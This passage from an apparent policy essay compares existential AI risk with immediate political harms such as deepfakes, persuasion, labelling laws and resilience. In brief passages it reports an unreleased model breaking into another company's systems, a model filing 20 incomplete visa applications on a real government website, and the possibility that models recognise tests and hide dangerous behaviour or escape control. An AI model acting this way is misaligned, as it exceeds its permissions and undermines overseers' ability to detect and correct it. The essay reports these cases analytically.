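*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

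In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if worry about existential harm had displaced other worries. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, although the second was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

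One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants in that experiment also consistently thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

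This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about misinformation or bias, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. A rating scale also lets people give every danger nine out of ten without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings too, which force a choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

### Money and lawmaking

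*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether the two concerns compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings, for example, has less time for one danger if it spends more on the other.

Even when it comes to money, the two concerns don't have to compete, because the total can grow. Suppose a group of foundations spends $10 million a year on the dangers of AI, half of it on research into political harm. Warnings about extinction then bring in new donors, and the total rises to $15 million. If the share for political harm drops to 40%, that research gets $6 million instead of $5 million. If the share drops to 30%, it gets $4.5 million, and the critics are right. Settling the question would take records of grants over many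 years and a good estimate of what donors would have given without the warnings.

California offers a small test of whether the two concerns compete in lawmaking. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on election deepfakes and vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive ones. A year later he signed a different frontier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so if the deepfake laws crowded out frontier regulation at all, they only delayed it.

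Attention to present harms might even help those who fear catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. However, someone who wants protection from unemployment may not support limits on training frontier models.

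### What frontier limits can't reach

The two concerns differ more in their remedies than in their claims on attention. Frontier laws usually apply above a threshold of computing power. California's applies to models whose developers used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train them. The European Union (EU) presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

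where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of California's threshold. Yet researchers trained a model of this size to persuade people about as well as GPT-4o. Even if California made its threshold a hundred times lower, the model would still fall below it, and no threshold can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

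Limits on frontier models could still reduce political harm after a delay. Today's most advanced models will be cheap to run in a few years, so a rule about which ones companies may release for download would affect which ones propagandists can run later.

Other measures apply whichever model a propagandist uses. Platforms can look for coordinated accounts and change how they rank posts, but they need staff to do so. According to the Integrity Institute article, many platforms employed thousands of specialists to protect the 2020 US election, then laid off such staff en masse before the 2024 election. Its author wants lawmakers and the public to put pressure on the platforms as well as on AI companies.

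Election offices can correct a false polling date quickly if they have the staff and voters know where to look. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that local officials in the United States no longer get the training and free services that the federal cybersecurity agency used to provide. He doubts restoring the money would be enough, because many officials no longer trust the federal government and would refuse the help. State officials told Hendrix at a conference that they had filled the gaps before the midterms.

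None of this would stop someone from using AI to make a disease, or stop a frontier model from escaping its developer's control.

### Persuasion in the laboratories' own rules

AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they test for and the precautions they take when a model reaches a given level. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

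The second version dropped persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Political persuasion is clearly measurable, since experiments have measured it many times, and the risk is arguably plausible. But propaganda is old, its effects usually take time, and voters can often undo them at the next election, so persuasion less clearly meets the last two criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

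Those measures partly suit the problem, because they address how people use a model and not just what it can do. But they apply only to OpenAI's own products, and the change removed a commitment to test each new model's persuasiveness against a published threshold.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of subjects for further research. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version, because other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. His objection is strongest if future models become far more persuasive than people, because voters might then be less able to undo the damage.

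OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces it to two causes unrelated to politics: an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems, and a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*.

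Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning a model's ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes an update a year later that still covered manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

The difference between the companies matters less for existing AI than it seems, because Google's rule concerns models with unusual powers of manipulation. A million ordinary posts, or a million polite letters to a government agency, could do political damage without any model coming near that level.

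### European and American law

The EU uses both approaches. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most powerful models to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, a few months after removing that risk from its own framework.

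The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also has transparency duties that don't depend on a model's size. Companies that provide generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must say that it is one, with lighter rules for obvious satire. Foreign influence operations will presumably ignore this duty. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

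Other European laws cover distribution. Large platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and the Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under this rule after Romania's annulled vote. Since October 2025, political adverts have had to show who paid for them and how they were targeted. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU. That closed one route for paid deepfakes, but it also deprived honest candidates of a cheap way to reach voters, and it did not affect unpaid posts.

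The United States has no federal law on deepfakes in election campaigns, but older laws cover some cases. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls applied to AI voices and fined the consultant responsible $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

States have taken most of the other action. By the end of 2025, 28 of them had laws on political deepfakes, which mostly require a disclaimer or ban deceptive fakes for a period before an election. Texas's 2019 law, for example, covers deepfake videos made to deceive and distributed within 30 days of an election. The ads that showed James Talarico singing came out in June, outside that period, and their sponsor could also argue that an obvious parody deceives nobody.

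Laws that reach further have been challenged in court, some successfully. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two of the California laws that Newsom signed in 2024. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because a 1996 federal law protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The other restricted people from distributing such content, and the judge ruled that it violated freedom of speech. He had noted earlier that the disclaimer it required on parodies would have filled Kohls's entire screen. X has sued to overturn a similar law in Minnesota.

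American lawmakers therefore have the most freedom to regulate the harms to which AI contributes least. They can punish someone for lying about the date of an election, whether or not that person used AI, but they have trouble restricting insulting fakes of politicians, which campaigns paid for in 2026. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts on AI, the states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. He is writing about AI safety in general, and the California rulings show that states would find it much harder to regulate political speech.

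### Whether labels and disclosure work

Most of these laws rely on telling people that something is artificial, which works well if the harm comes from mistaking a fake for a record of real events but doesn't help much if it comes from an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, which moved their opinions by almost 10 points on average. Some participants were told that AI had written the message, and nearly all of them believed it, but they were no less persuaded.

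Labels can also make people doubt true information. In two experiments with 4,976 people, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people judged headlines less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated". This held for both true and false headlines, whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A newspaper that honestly discloses a small use of AI could therefore lose trust to a rival that hides it.

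AI disclaimers on political ads seem to work partly as a penalty. In a 2024 experiment by Brennen and colleagues at New York University, viewers thought less of fictional candidates whose ads carried one. Requiring disclaimers could therefore discourage candidates from using deepfakes if the rule applies to everyone, but a rule that is easy to evade mostly punishes those who obey it. More than two-thirds of the AI ads that researchers identified in the midterms had no disclaimer.

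Provenance records are a more ambitious idea. A camera or an AI generator attaches to each file a signed record of where it came from and any later edits. Platforms then have to preserve the record and show it to users. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it.

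Partial labelling can mislead people who rely on it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30 of them. Of the 970 unlabelled pictures, 70 are AI-generated, or about 7%, compared with 10% of the feed before labelling. A missing label therefore justifies only slightly less suspicion, and someone who takes it as proof that a picture is real will be wrong 70 times. Some fakes will always lack a label because some free generators add no marks.

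For this reason, provenance may be more useful for proving that real recordings are real. If a news agency's cameras sign every picture, the agency can answer a politician who calls one of them fake. That would reduce the liar's dividend for public events, but it would help less with secret recordings, whose makers often have good reason to stay anonymous.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Incident reporting, in which companies or victims tell an authority when AI has caused harm or nearly done so, could help with both dangers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website after a practice version failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to report them (Hoefer, 2026,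 *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

A reporting system built around a few large developers would miss most political harm, because those companies can't see what people do with a free model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Their most worrying example is a technical one, in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The same gap exists in politics, where reports would have to come from election offices, courts and newsrooms. A good reporting system would have collected cases of flooded government services as they happened, instead of leaving Schmitz and colleagues to search for them afterwards.

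Independent testing can serve both concerns too. The UK AI Security Institute has already run the largest experiment on chatbot persuasion and some of the most important tests of frontier models' behaviour, with access that few universities could get. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would test its models from inside the company, examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders with such access could also study persuasion, and answer questions about real users where academics can only estimate the answers.

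The broadest remedy for both concerns is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither aligning the models nor keeping them from people who would misuse them can be enough, and society needs a range of defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these.

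Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower progress as the main way to stay safe. The second tries to protect existing institutions from change. They think institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. An agency overwhelmed by AI-written comments, for example, needs reform because it can neither stop people from using chatbots nor keep having staff read every letter.

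For such reform, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that agencies could test their systems under a simulated flood of submissions before a real one arrives. Each institution could also decide in advance which uses of AI require which safeguards. A court might let AI draft internal memos freely, but if AI began to recommend sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, and have a human approve each decision.

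There is a strong case for resilience against political harm, which has many sources and can't be stopped at any one of them. Resilience would also help with some frontier dangers, since trusted health officials and hospitals with spare capacity would be useful in a pandemic whether or not AI had helped to cause it. It offers much less protection if the first failure is too large or too fast to recover from, which is what people most concerned about frontier capabilities fear. They can support resilience and still want limits on the most dangerous systems.

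Resilience is also a vague goal, and it can shift responsibility from companies to everyone else. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) puts deepfakes under "AI resilience", separately from the safety of frontier models. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the company's charitable foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience", a label that could cover almost anything. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a method for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. A method like this would let outsiders check whether the money was making a difference.

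### The two risks compared

The table compares political harm from moderately capable AI with catastrophe from frontier AI. The likelihood estimates depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe.

| | Political harm from existing AI | Catastrophe from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Some harm is already happening, such as strain on courts and agencies; large effects on national politics are unproven | None so far; estimates for 2030 run from 0.01% to above 20%, depending on who is asked and what counts |
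| Severity | Usually limited to one election, institution or country; greater if it weakens the response to another disaster | From millions of deaths to human extinction |
| Reversibility | Mostly recoverable within years, though trust may return slowly | Possibly permanent |
| Visibility | Fakes are often easy to find; their effects on votes and trust are hard to measure | Warning signs appear in tests and incidents; models that recognise a test may hide others |
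| Who can act | Platforms, lawmakers, election offices, courts, news organisations and AI companies | Mainly a few AI companies and the governments able to regulate them |
| Quality of evidence | Many randomised experiments, but few measurements from real campaigns and almost none over several years | Good tests of some dangerous abilities; only forecasts and arguments about the catastrophe itself |
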